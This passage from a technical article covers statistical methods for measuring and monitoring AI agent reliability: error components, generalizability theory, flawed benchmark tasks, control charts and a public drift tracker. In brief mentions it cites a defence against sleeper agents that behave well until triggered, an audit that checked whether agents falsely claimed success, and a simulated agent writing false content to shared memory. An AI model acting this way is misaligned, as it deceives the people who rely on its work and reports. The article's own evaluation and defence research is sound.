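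which is 0.070 for one run. More runs shrink only the second term, so the standard error can never fall below √(0.16/50) = 0.057.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error for this suite | Standard error for the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 probes, 1 run each | 50 | 4.2 points | 7.0 points |
| 50 probes, 5 runs each | 250 | 1.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 50 probes, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 0 | 5.7 points |
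| 250 probes, 1 run each | 250 | 1.9 points | 3.1 points |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted this distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar items "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual error bar (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of their number) is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

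In the 50-probe example, the usual formula gives a standard error of 7.0 points whichever question the operator is asking. The operator can't correct this figure with only one run per probe, because the 50 results look the same whether some probes have a pass rate of 0.95 and others 0.15, or all have a pass rate of 0.55.

Measured variance components give similar results. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks, the variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. For a single pass through the tasks, that implies a standard error of 2.1 points for the score on those 87 tasks and 4.6 points for the score on all tasks of that kind. Repeating the same tasks could not reduce the second error below 4.1 points. The variance between tasks, which counts as signal in the ratio ρ from the first section, is a source of error when the goal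 is to estimate performance on the whole pool.

The distinction also limits a much-quoted result on how many runs an evaluation needs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes through a 500-task coding benchmark each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. Their figures follow the formula

passes = 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the score between passes and Δ is the true difference. At their median σ of 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 passes and a 1-point difference takes 36. By the same formula, the shop would need about eight weeks of daily runs per agent to distinguish two agents whose usage-times-cost scores differ by 2 points.

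σ describes only how scores vary between runs on the same 500 tasks. One agent averaged 34.4%, and a single pass at that level has a standard error of about 2.1 points as an estimate of the agent's score on all such tasks. Run noise and the choice of tasks each contribute 1.5 points, which combine by adding their squares. Averaging nine passes reduces the run noise to 0.5 points but doesn't change the error from the choice of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is an extreme case, with 52 runs per pairing on a single task, which describe that task in detail but provide no information about how tasks differ.

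A careful evaluation can report both the error from run-to-run variation and the error from the choice of tasks. *DeltaScience* (2026) runs agents five times on 65 scientific tasks and uses the repeats to estimate run-to-run variance. It also resamples the 65 tasks 5,000 times to estimate how much the result depends on which tasks were included.

The operator picked the shop's four probes to cover four kinds of work, so they are not a random sample. The standard errors in the previous section are therefore correct for those four probes but don't account for variation across other look-ups or refunds. To make a claim about refunds in general, the operator would have to draw several refund probes from the shop's records.

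### Comparing two agents on the same probes

A comparison between two agents can be much more precise than either agent's score if both attempt the same probes. Suppose a new version of the agent tested on 50 probes passes every probe 5 percentage points more often. The true difference is 5 points whichever probes the operator drew, so the choice of probes adds no error. With ten runs per probe, the measured difference has a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error would be 8.2 points if the operator had drawn a separate suite for each version.

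Real improvements are less uniform, but pairing still helps a lot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models with around 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing the results or averaging many answers per problem lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

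Across many evaluations, Wang found that once results are paired, the noise from repeated answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. More runs therefore help when comparing two similar versions of an agent, though they do little to improve an estimate of its performance on all tasks. Most of Wang's data come from language models answering questions, but they include a coding benchmark for agents.

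### How a pilot study divides the budget

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, turns these calculations into a method. The operator decides what the score should measure and which conditions the result should hold across, runs a small pilot to estimate the variance components, and uses them to predict the precision of other designs. For n probes with r runs each, the coefficient for ranking agents is

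G = σ²_agent / (σ²_agent + σ²_agent×probe / n + σ²_run / (n × r))

The generalizability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores the agents would get with unlimited probes and runs. It leaves out differences in difficulty that affect every agent equally, because they can't change the ranking. Days, graders and environments each add an error term, divided by the number of days, graders or environments in the test.

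Suppose the shop runs several agents five times on each of 20 pilot probes. The average variance among the five repeats estimates the run component. The operator finds the agent-and-probe component by taking each agent's pass rate on each probe and removing the agent's overall average and the probe's overall difficulty. The variance of what remains includes a fifth of the run component, which the operator subtracts. Say the estimates are 0.010 for the agent component, 0.040 for the agent-and-probe component, and 0.090 for the run component.

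| Design | Total runs | G |
|---|---|---|
| 4 probes, 20 runs each | 80 | 0.47 |
| 4 probes, 100 runs each | 400 | 0.49 |
| 20 probes, 4 runs each | 80 | 0.76 |
| 80 probes, 1 run each | 80 | 0.86 |

With these components, doing five times as many runs of the same four probes barely raises G, while spreading the original 80 runs over 20 probes raises it from 0.47 to 0.76.

New probes also cost money, since somebody has to write and check them. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per probe is

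r = √((σ²_run / σ²_agent×probe) × (cost of a new probe / cost of a run))

If creating a probe costs as much as 100 runs, the best choice is 15 runs per probe. If the shop can generate a probe from its records for the cost of four runs, the best choice falls to 3. An operator who will use the same probes every day for a year can spread their cost over the year, which favours using more probes.

A pilot can also include graders. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used 30 writers, two tasks of each type, two human raters and seven AI raters to estimate the variance components, then projected the reliability of other combinations.

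Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems, each a model with its harness, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models regardless of harness. The nine benchmarks from Princeton's leaderboard each used only two or three harnesses, and some models do much better with one than with another. Adding harnesses reduces the error this causes, but adding tasks does not, so even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the coefficient by no more than 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient for performance across varied tasks from 0.44 to 0.75.

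G also depends on how much the agents differ, so the high figures may not apply to the shop's choice, even though it is buying a complete system. In the pilot, the agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the shop instead compares versions of one agent whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the other components stay the same, G for the 80-probe design falls from 0.86 to 0.20. A benchmark that reliably ranks weak and strong agents can therefore be nearly useless for choosing between two good ones. For tracking a single agent, the standard error is more informative than G.

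### Borrowing strength between similar probes

More probes for the same budget means fewer runs of each, and so a very imprecise pass rate for any one of them. A hierarchical model eases this by assuming that similar probes have similar pass rates, and moves each probe's estimate towards the average of its group. In its simplest form,

estimate = w × own pass rate + (1 − w) × group average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

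where τ² is the variance of the true pass rates within the group, and σ²/n is the sampling variance of one probe's pass rate.

Suppose the shop writes ten versions of the refund probe and runs each ten times. The group average is 0.86, and the true pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, so τ² is 0.0025. The sampling variance is 0.86 × 0.14 / 10 = 0.012, which gives w = 0.17. If one version passes only 6 of its 10 runs, its estimate is 0.17 × 0.60 + 0.83 × 0.86 = 0.82. The model attributes most of the shortfall to chance. If the same version passed 60 of 100 runs, w and the estimate would both be 0.68.

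The model improves the estimates for individual probes. When all ten versions have equal weights and equal numbers of runs, its adjustments cancel and the group's average stays the same. The estimates can mislead if the probes are less alike than the model assumes. For example, if a software update broke one version of the refund task, the model would at first hide most of the drop in that version's score, so a gate such as the one on probe C should use that probe's own results.

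Keller and colleagues recommend a fuller version, the generalized linear mixed model, which predicts the log-odds of success from the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. They tested it on 22 language models and three question sets. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. In NIST's example, the language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies. On the table set, results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more for the table set, while adding runs would improve it more for the fallacy set.

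### When failures share a cause

Take the earlier case in which the order tool is healthy or degraded equally often, and probe D passes 90% or 50% of the time accordingly. Suppose now that each condition lasts a whole day. The usual formula, which assumes independent runs, gives a standard error of 0.10 for a day's 20 runs, but all 20 share the same condition. The variance between days is 0.04 and the average variance within a day is 0.17, so the true standard error is

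√(0.04 + 0.17/20) = 0.22

The general rule for groups of m runs is to multiply the usual variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the share of the variance that runs in the same group have in common. Here ρ is 0.04/0.21 = 0.19 and the multiplier is 4.6, so 20 runs on one day give about as much precision as four independent runs. Spreading them over 20 days would bring the standard error back to 0.10.

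A cause that affects every probe at once reduces the composite's precision more than causes that affect each probe separately. If a slow server moved all four pass rates up or down together by a typical 3 points from day to day, the standard error of the equal-weight score would rise from 3.4 to 4.5 points, compared with 3.7 if the pass rates moved independently by the same amount. An operator can check for such effects by comparing the actual spread of the daily scores with the spread the formula predicts.

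Sediqin and colleagues tested the same Sonnet agent in two separate campaigns. In one, 25.3% of 87 tasks changed band between runs. In the other, which used 50 of those tasks, 23 (46.0%) changed band, compared with about 13 expected at the first campaign's rate. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so conditions probably differed between the campaigns.

Anthropic has measured the effect of one shared cause, computing resources. Its engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended memory and processing power to no limit. Under strict enforcement, 5.8% of tasks hit infrastructure errors, for example because a brief spike in memory use made the system shut down the agent's workspace. At three times the recommended resources, the infrastructure error rate fell to 2.1%, but the success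 rate did not change significantly because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. The benchmark had become easier because agents could install large software packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. In total, the success rate varied by the 6 points mentioned in the first section. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, a less demanding coding benchmark, providing five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

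Error bars from repeated runs on one set-up can't reveal such a shift, because every run has the same limits. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points until the set-ups are documented and matched. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but did not measure the effect. The shop could guard against this variation by spreading the 20 runs of each probe over the day.

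### Faulty tasks and wrong marks

Marking errors bias the score, and they also make agents look more alike. Suppose the grader fails a share a of the good runs and passes a share b of the bad ones. An agent with a true pass rate p then has a recorded rate of

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

With a = 0.02 and b = 0.20, a true pass rate of 0.95 on probe C is measured as 0.941, and a worse agent's 0.85 is measured as 0.863. The measured gap is therefore 7.8 points instead of 10. More runs would reduce the uncertainty around 7.8 but would not bring the estimate closer to 10.

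Faulty tasks can distort the score far more. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues compared the results with and without those tasks. Removing them raised accuracy considerably for all agents and improved predictability and safety for almost all, since an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, which is unsurprising for consistency because an agent that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent.

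Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, separately examined records of the agents' runs on the airline tasks and found errors in 25 of the tasks. Nine tasks conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Those two figures imply an average pass^5 of 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which made up half of the benchmark. The check looked for good work that the benchmark had marked as failed, so it would have missed errors in the agents' favour.

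Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, reject correct solutions over details missing from the instructions, while others are so thin that incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, then withdrew the recommendation later that year after an audit. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and panels of five software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

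OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same close review, so the true figure could be higher. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%, so some broken tasks can still be passed.

Sediqin and colleagues audited individual marks instead of tasks. They re-ran the benchmark's own grading code on the saved work of five agents. For each agent, two to nine recorded passes became failures, and one or two recorded failures became passes. The code returned the same result each time it graded the same output, so random marking noise does not explain the disagreements. They also checked whether the agent had actually computed its answer, whether it had falsely claimed success, and whether five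 new runs all fell in the same band. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) held up on regrading and on all three of these checks, compared with 76 of 180 (42.2%) on Terminal-Bench.

Despite those low shares, the remaining passes may still have been correct. One failure in five runs is enough to fail the stability check, and an agent with a true pass rate of 0.95 has a 23% chance of failing at least once. On Terminal-Bench, instability was the main reason for rejection.

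The repeated runs also showed that selecting only successes biases the score upward. When a task with a recorded pass was unstable, its new runs scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on average, depending on the agent, while tasks with recorded failures tended to improve. Across all tasks, the average rose by at most 0.03. A pass is more likely to have been a lucky run than an unlucky one, so an operator who reports the results from an agent's best day will overstate its reliability even if every run is scored correctly.

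## How is the score updated, and when is a fall in it real?

With usage-times-cost weights, the shop's agent has a true score of 0.940. A single day's runs measure it with a standard error of 0.038, so on an ordinary day the operator might see 0.90 or 0.97. A running score reduces this variation by averaging over several days, but it is slower to show a real fall because the good days before the fall keep the average up for a while.

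### Updating the score each day

The simplest running score is a rolling window, the average of the last few days. A seven-day window cuts the standard error to 0.038/√7 = 0.014 and shows a lasting fall in full after a week. Its drawback is that each day's score drops out of the average all at once. If a server failure pulls one day's score down to 0.50, the seven-day average drops by 6 points, then jumps back up a week later even though nothing changed that day.

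The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts introduced for quality control in 1959, avoids the jump by letting old days fade:

S_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)S_(t−1)

Here x_t is today's score, S_(t−1) is yesterday's running score, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, today's result gets 10% of the weight, yesterday's 9%, the day before's 8.1%, and so on.

If the agent's true score falls and stays down, the running score drops on average by a fraction 1 − (1 − λ)^t of that fall after t days. For λ = 0.1, the fraction is 1 − 0.9^7 = 0.52 after a week and reaches 90% after 22 days.

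The noise follows from the same rule. If the daily scores are independent with standard deviation σ, the variance V of the running score settles where V = λ²σ² + (1 − λ)²V. Solving for V gives a long-run standard deviation of

σ√(λ/(2 − λ))

which for λ = 0.1 is 23% of the daily figure.

| λ | Long-run standard error of the shop's score | Rolling window with the same noise | Share of a lasting fall visible after 7 days |
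|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 39 days | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 19 days | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.016 | 6 days | 92% |

The EWMA with λ = 0.1 reacts faster at first than the 19-day window but takes longer to show the whole fall. After a week, it shows 52% of the fall, against 37% for the window. It shows 86% after 19 days, when the window shows all of it.

A third method keeps counts instead of averages. It goes back to Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who wanted to turn buyers' feedback about an online seller into a rating. They started from the Beta distribution described earlier and added a forgetting factor because a seller's behaviour may change. Applied once a day to a probe, with a forgetting factor δ, the rule is

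passes_t = δ × passes_(t−1) + today's passes

failures_t = δ × failures_(t−1) + today's failures

estimate = (passes_t + 1) / (passes_t + failures_t + 2)

The score weights all past results equally at δ = 1 and counts only today's at δ = 0. The operator needs to store only two numbers per probe. Jøsang and Ismail also allow one piece of feedback to be partly positive and partly negative, which would suit a probe with partial credit.

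With 20 runs a day and δ = 0.9, the total count settles at 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 runs. The estimate is then the same as an EWMA with λ = 0.1, apart from the two imaginary runs that the prior adds. The counts have the advantage of also giving an interval. If the agent is stable, that interval is somewhat wide, because it is based on 200 runs while the estimate has the sampling error of 380 (20 runs on each of the 19 equivalent days). The extra width is a rough allowance for the chance that the agent has changed.

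*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) points out that forgetting also limits certainty. With a factor of 0.9 applied at every observation, the counts never exceed the equivalent of ten observations, however long the record is. (The paper gives the limit as eight, which doesn't match its own formula.) An operator who copied a factor of 0.9 from such a system and applied it after every run would have a score that mostly reflected the last ten runs, or half a day.

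The ceiling that forgetting puts on a score can make a threshold impossible to reach. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that controls what information an agent may read and act on. Each agent has a Beta score based on its recent operations, weighted by how sensitive the information was. The agent can earn a more trusted level if this score exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. Starting from the prior Beta(1, 1), exceeding 0.98 takes 49 successes in a row. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 per operation, no record could reach that threshold, because the estimate could not exceed 11/12, or 0.917.

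ElSalamouny and colleagues found no method in the literature for choosing the forgetting factor λ. They found only a suggestion by Buchegger and others to use 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of observations over which behaviour should be roughly constant, and nobody had said how to estimate m. A team that tests every day will probably find it easier to start from the delay it can tolerate and read λ from a table like the one above.

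### When no tests arrive

Some days have no runs because test systems break or budgets run out. According to JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2026), control-chart software can either restart the average at its target after a gap or continue from its last value.

Some trust scores for agents do something else and let the number drift towards a neutral value. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built software that chooses between contradictory claims when several agents write to one shared memory. Each agent has a trust score for each subject, equal to its share of correct claims so far. If the agent goes quiet, half of the distance between its score and 0.5 disappears every 30 days:

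T_now = 0.5 + (T_last − 0.5) × 2^(−days/30)

An untested agent's score moves toward 0.5 because a good record from months ago is weaker evidence about the agent today. This is sensible for deciding whose claim to believe, but it works badly for a reliability score. If the shop's test system went down for three days, the agent's score would drop from 0.940 to 0.911 without a single failure, which looks just like a real fall. A bad agent's score would rise from 0.20 to 0.35 after 30 days without a test. The value of 0.5 is also far from neutral for probes that most agents pass nine times in ten.

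A gap in testing leaves the operator less certain about the agent, and an interval can show this. For high-stakes decisions, Jlassi and colleagues use the lower end of the Wilson interval, which is 0.60 after 9 correct claims out of 10 and 0.83 after 90 out of 100. Discounting old counts similarly widens the interval as time passes without tests. Probe C's counts settle at about 190 passes and 10 failures, which gives an estimate of 0.946 with a standard deviation of 0.016. After a week without tests, the estimate falls only to 0.941. After 30 days it is 0.86, but the standard deviation has grown to 0.10, so a reader who sees the interval should not mistake the fall for evidence against the agent. A chart should also show the date of the last run.

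### Penalising failures more than successes

Many trust scores fall faster than they rise. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, defend teams of agents against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour. Each audited interaction updates a Beta score, but an unsafe one counts Ψ times as much as a safe one:

α_(t+1) = α_t + ω × safe

β_(t+1) = β_t + ω × Ψ × unsafe

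trust = α / (α + β)

"Safe" and "unsafe" are each 0 or 1, ω is larger for critical tasks, and Ψ is much greater than 1. If an agent's trust falls below a threshold such as 0.3, the system isolates it and replaces it with a fresh copy. The penalty makes it hard for an agent to gain trust through good behaviour and then use that trust to carry out an attack.

The resulting number is no longer an estimate of how often the agent succeeds. For an agent with pass rate p, it settles at

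p / (p + Ψ(1 − p))

With Ψ = 10, a value chosen here for illustration, the shop's pass rates of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 would become scores of 0.83, 0.66, 0.47 and 0.19. A threshold of 0.3 would correspond to a failure rate of 19%. Readers who read probe B's score of 0.47 as a pass rate would think about half of all refunds go wrong.

The penalty doesn't help to detect a fall either, because it magnifies chance fluctuations as well as real changes. If probe C's pass rate dropped from 0.95 to 0.85, its penalised score would go from 0.66 to 0.36, almost three times the change in the pass rate. But small chance fluctuations around 0.95 would become almost five times as large.

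*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that a trust score can fall slowly, even with penalties, when old evidence never loses weight. The system scores each agent that writes to a shared memory and blocks any agent whose score is below 0.3. In a simulation, an agent worked normally for 100 operations and then wrote false content for another 100, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. If each harmful operation added the same amount to the negative count, the score crossed 0.3 only after about 77 of them. The paper's stated rule starts every agent at 1.0 and adds or subtracts small amounts, such as −0.03 for flagged content, but the simulation used Beta scores that started at 0.667.

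These trust scores are all based on an agent's ordinary operations rather than fixed probes, and they were tested on attackers and conflicting claims. They are examples of updating rules and provide no evidence that the resulting number tracks reliability. A shop that cares more about failures than successes can keep its pass rates as plain estimates and express that preference in the cost weights, the gate on probe C or the alarm threshold.

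### Telling a fall from noise

If probe C's pass rate falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the shop pays out twice as many forbidden refunds, and the true score falls by 0.037, about one daily standard error. The standard tool for detecting such a change is a control chart, which compares each new result with a limit based on a period when the process was stable.

The oldest kind, the Shewhart chart, compares each day's score separately with a limit, usually three standard errors from the average. For the shop, the lower limit is 0.940 − 3 × 0.038 = 0.825. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that such charts are slow to detect small shifts. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this chart takes an average of 44 days to detect a fall of one standard error.

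An EWMA chart applies the limit to the running score, which has less noise. Rogue Wave's worked example uses λ = 0.1 and limits at 2.7 standard errors. The same settings would put the shop's lower limit at 0.940 − 2.7 × 0.0088 = 0.916. After the slip on probe C, the running score falls gradually towards 0.903 and crosses the limit after about ten days on average.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls instead. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. To detect falls, the operator calculates

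C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + (μ − k − x_t))

and raises an alarm when C_t exceeds h. Here μ is the baseline score, and k is an allowance for ordinary bad luck, usually half the fall that the operator wants to detect. A good day reduces the sum, but never below zero, so a long run of good days can't build up credit that would hide a later fall.

For the shop, μ = 0.940, k = 0.019 and h = 0.182. A day's score adds to the sum only if it is below μ − k = 0.921, and it adds the difference.

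| Day | Score | 0.921 − score | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.95 | −0.029 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.021 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.051 | 0.113 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.071 | 0.184 (alarm) |

None of the scores on these six days came near the Shewhart limit of 0.825. If the true score has fallen by 0.037, the CUSUM grows by an average of 0.018 a day and takes about ten days to reach 0.182.

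On every chart, reducing false alarms delays the detection of real falls. Engineers measure both with the average run length, the average number of results until an alarm. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* has tables of average run lengths for choosing λ and the limit together. The following figures are for normally distributed daily scores and alarms on the low side only.

| Rule | Days between false alarms | Delay for a fall of 1 standard error | Delay for a fall of 2 standard errors |
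|---|---|---|---|
| One day below 1.645 standard errors | 20 | 4 days | 2 days |
| One day below 3 standard errors | 741 | 44 days | 6 days |
| EWMA, λ = 0.1, limit 2.7 | About 740 | About 10 days | About 4 days |
| CUSUM, h = 0.182 | About 740 | 10 days | 4 days |
| CUSUM, h = 0.153 | About 340 | 8 days | 3 days |

At about the same false-alarm rate, the EWMA and CUSUM charts detect the smaller fall in less than a quarter of the time the one-day limit takes. The two charts perform about equally well, so an operator who already publishes an EWMA may as well add limits to it. The limits should be narrower in the chart's first days, as SAS explains, because the average starts at the target and has not had time to drift from it.

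However, the normal distribution fits a suite like the shop's poorly. Each failure on probe C lowers the day's score by 0.037, and five are enough to cross the Shewhart limit on their own. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of a false alarm on a given day is 0.7%, or one every 136 days instead of every 741. Real falls also show up sooner than in the table, because the score varies more when failures are more common. The slip on C would trigger the one-day limit after about 13 days on average, not 44. An operator should therefore set limits by simulating the suite with its actual pass rates and numbers of runs. The limits have to be wider still if a shared cause, such as a slow server, adds to the daily variation.

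### Looking every day

The rule in the top row of the table, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, sounds strict because researchers use the same level for a single experiment. But the shop checks every day. Over 30 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^30 = 0.79

If the operator also checks the four probes separately, there are 120 checks a month and a false alarm is almost certain. Daily checks of a running score are not independent, because consecutive values share most of their data. This lowers the 79% chance of a false alarm, but the chance stays well above 5%.

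A fixed number of checks is easy to correct for. Dividing the 5% by 30 gives a level of 0.17% per check, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the month below 5%. But monitoring has no planned end, and this correction doesn't cover the checks the operator will want to make in month two.

Sequential tests solve this by allowing for any number of looks in advance. Abraham Wald developed the first widely used one in the 1940s. One way to understand such a test is as a bet that probe C's pass rate has fallen from 0.95 to 0.90. The bet starts with a stake of 1. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each pass multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. If the pass rate is still 0.95, the average multiplier is

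0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

so the game is fair. A player in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, however long the game goes on. The operator can therefore look after every run and sound the alarm when the stake reaches 20, with a total risk of false alarm of no more than 5%. If the pass rate really has fallen to 0.90, the stake gets there after about 145 runs, just over a week at 20 runs a day.

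This test detects a fall more slowly the longer the agent has been healthy, because the stake shrinks during that time. After 60 good days, the stake would typically be about two billionths, and a fall that began then would take about 56 days to detect instead of 7. Resetting the stake to 1 whenever it drops below 1 prevents this delay. The logarithm of the stake is then a running sum that never drops below zero, which is a CUSUM. The resets remove the lifetime guarantee, so a CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, and the operator can only choose how often. A sequential test is better for a question with a starting date, such as whether last Monday's update made the agent worse, and a CUSUM is better for permanent monitoring.

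### A public tracker and its January alarm

A public tracker run by MarginLab, an independent group, illustrates several of these problems. It tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on about 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* says the group started the tracker after Anthropic admitted in September 2025 that faults had degraded its models' answers. The tracker uses Claude Code's ordinary command-line program without a special harness, so that the results match what customers get. It treats each task as an independent pass or fail and reports 95% intervals by day, week and month.

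In January 2026, the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% over 655 runs, against a baseline of 58%, and flagged the decline as statistically significant. The announcement drew hundreds of comments on Hacker News, many from users who felt it confirmed their impressions.

Whether the tracker flags a 4-point fall as significant depends on how it treats the 58% baseline. If it treats 58% as exact, the standard error of 655 runs is 1.9 points and any change above 3.8 points is significant, so the fall just qualifies. But the baseline was also measured, and if that took another 655 runs, the difference would have a standard error of 2.7 points and only a change above 5.4 points would be significant. The baseline would need more than 5,000 runs for a 4-point fall to remain significant. At 50 runs a day, that would take over 100 days, and the model being tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had been out for about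 two months.

The tracker's published thresholds suggest that it left out this uncertainty. In January it required a one-day change of 14.0 points, close to the 13.7 that the formula gives for 50 new runs and an exact baseline. For a pass rate of 55%, the later thresholds, from the tracker's version with Claude Opus 4.6, compare with the formula as follows.

| Runs | Published threshold | Formula, exact baseline | Formula, baseline from as many runs |
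|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (a day) | 13.8 points | 13.8 | 19.5 |
| 350 (a week) | 4.8 points | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | 2.6 | 3.7 |

The published weekly and monthly thresholds are smaller than the formula gives, even when the baseline is treated as exact. A tracker also can't reliably detect a fall equal to its threshold, because if the true pass rate drops by exactly that amount, the measured change will exceed the threshold only about half the time.

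An error in the other direction partly offsets this. If the 50 tasks are the same every day, the formula overstates the noise, as it did for the previous section's 50-probe suite (7.0 points instead of 4.2). If the noise here were smaller by the same proportion, a fall of 4 points over 655 runs would be significant even against a baseline of 655 runs. Telling whether it was significant would take the task-by-task results, not just the headline percentages. The tracker also repeated its daily, weekly and monthly tests every day, which gave it many chances to mistake noise for a fall. The January decline is therefore weak evidence that the agent had got worse.

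A known fault explains little of the fall. A member of the Claude Code team said that Anthropic introduced a harness problem on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. A fall of 4 percentage points over 655 runs means about 26 fewer successes. For two days of 50 tasks each to account for all of them, the pass rate on those days would have had to drop from 58% to 32%.

In the Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, a co-creator of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the results. That would shrink the daily standard error from 7 points to about 1. MarginLab's 50 tasks cost roughly $100 to $150 a day at Anthropic's standard prices, so the larger schedule would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. For most operators, waiting for a week or a month of results is the affordable way to get the same precision.

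### When the model, the prompt or the suite changes

A running score is meaningful only while the old results still describe the agent. If the shop switches to a new model and keeps the same EWMA running with λ = 0.1, 48% of the score's weight still comes from the old model's results a week later, so the score describes neither agent. A change of model, system prompt or harness should start a new series with its own baseline.

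Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, sets a separate baseline for each version on another public tracker, using the median of the first 14 days after release. The baseline was about 54% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7. With a single baseline of 54%, the newer version could have lost 10 points without falling below it. Brown sells access to many competing models and so has an interest in showing that any one of them can get worse, but the method is sound. Two weeks is still a short baseline, however. For the shop, 14 days give a baseline score with a standard error of 0.010, so a later week would have to differ from it by 3.5 points to be significant, compared with 2.8 if the baseline were exact.

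The baseline should stay fixed once it is set, because a baseline that rolls forward with the data hides slow declines. Suppose the shop's agent loses a tenth of a point every day and the operator compares each week with the 30 days before it. The difference is always about 1.9 points, too small to trigger an alarm, even after the agent has lost 9 points in three months.

The operator can estimate how much of a change in the score comes from a new version by running the old and new agents side by side on the same probes and days, so that a slow server or a faulty tool affects both. The shop would know the difference between the two scores to within 2.8 points either way after two weeks, and to within 2.0 after four.

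Replacing probes calls for the same treatment, with one agent attempting both suites. This matters to anyone using SWE-Bench Pro, because OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If the agent scores 0.94 on the old suite and 0.91 on the new one, adding 0.03 to all later scores would not reliably make them comparable, because the gap has its own error and may differ for other agents. The chart should instead show a break, with the two overlapping stretches visible. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page carries a notice that the organisation significantly upgraded its test harness in February 2026, so readers at least know to be careful when comparing results across that date.

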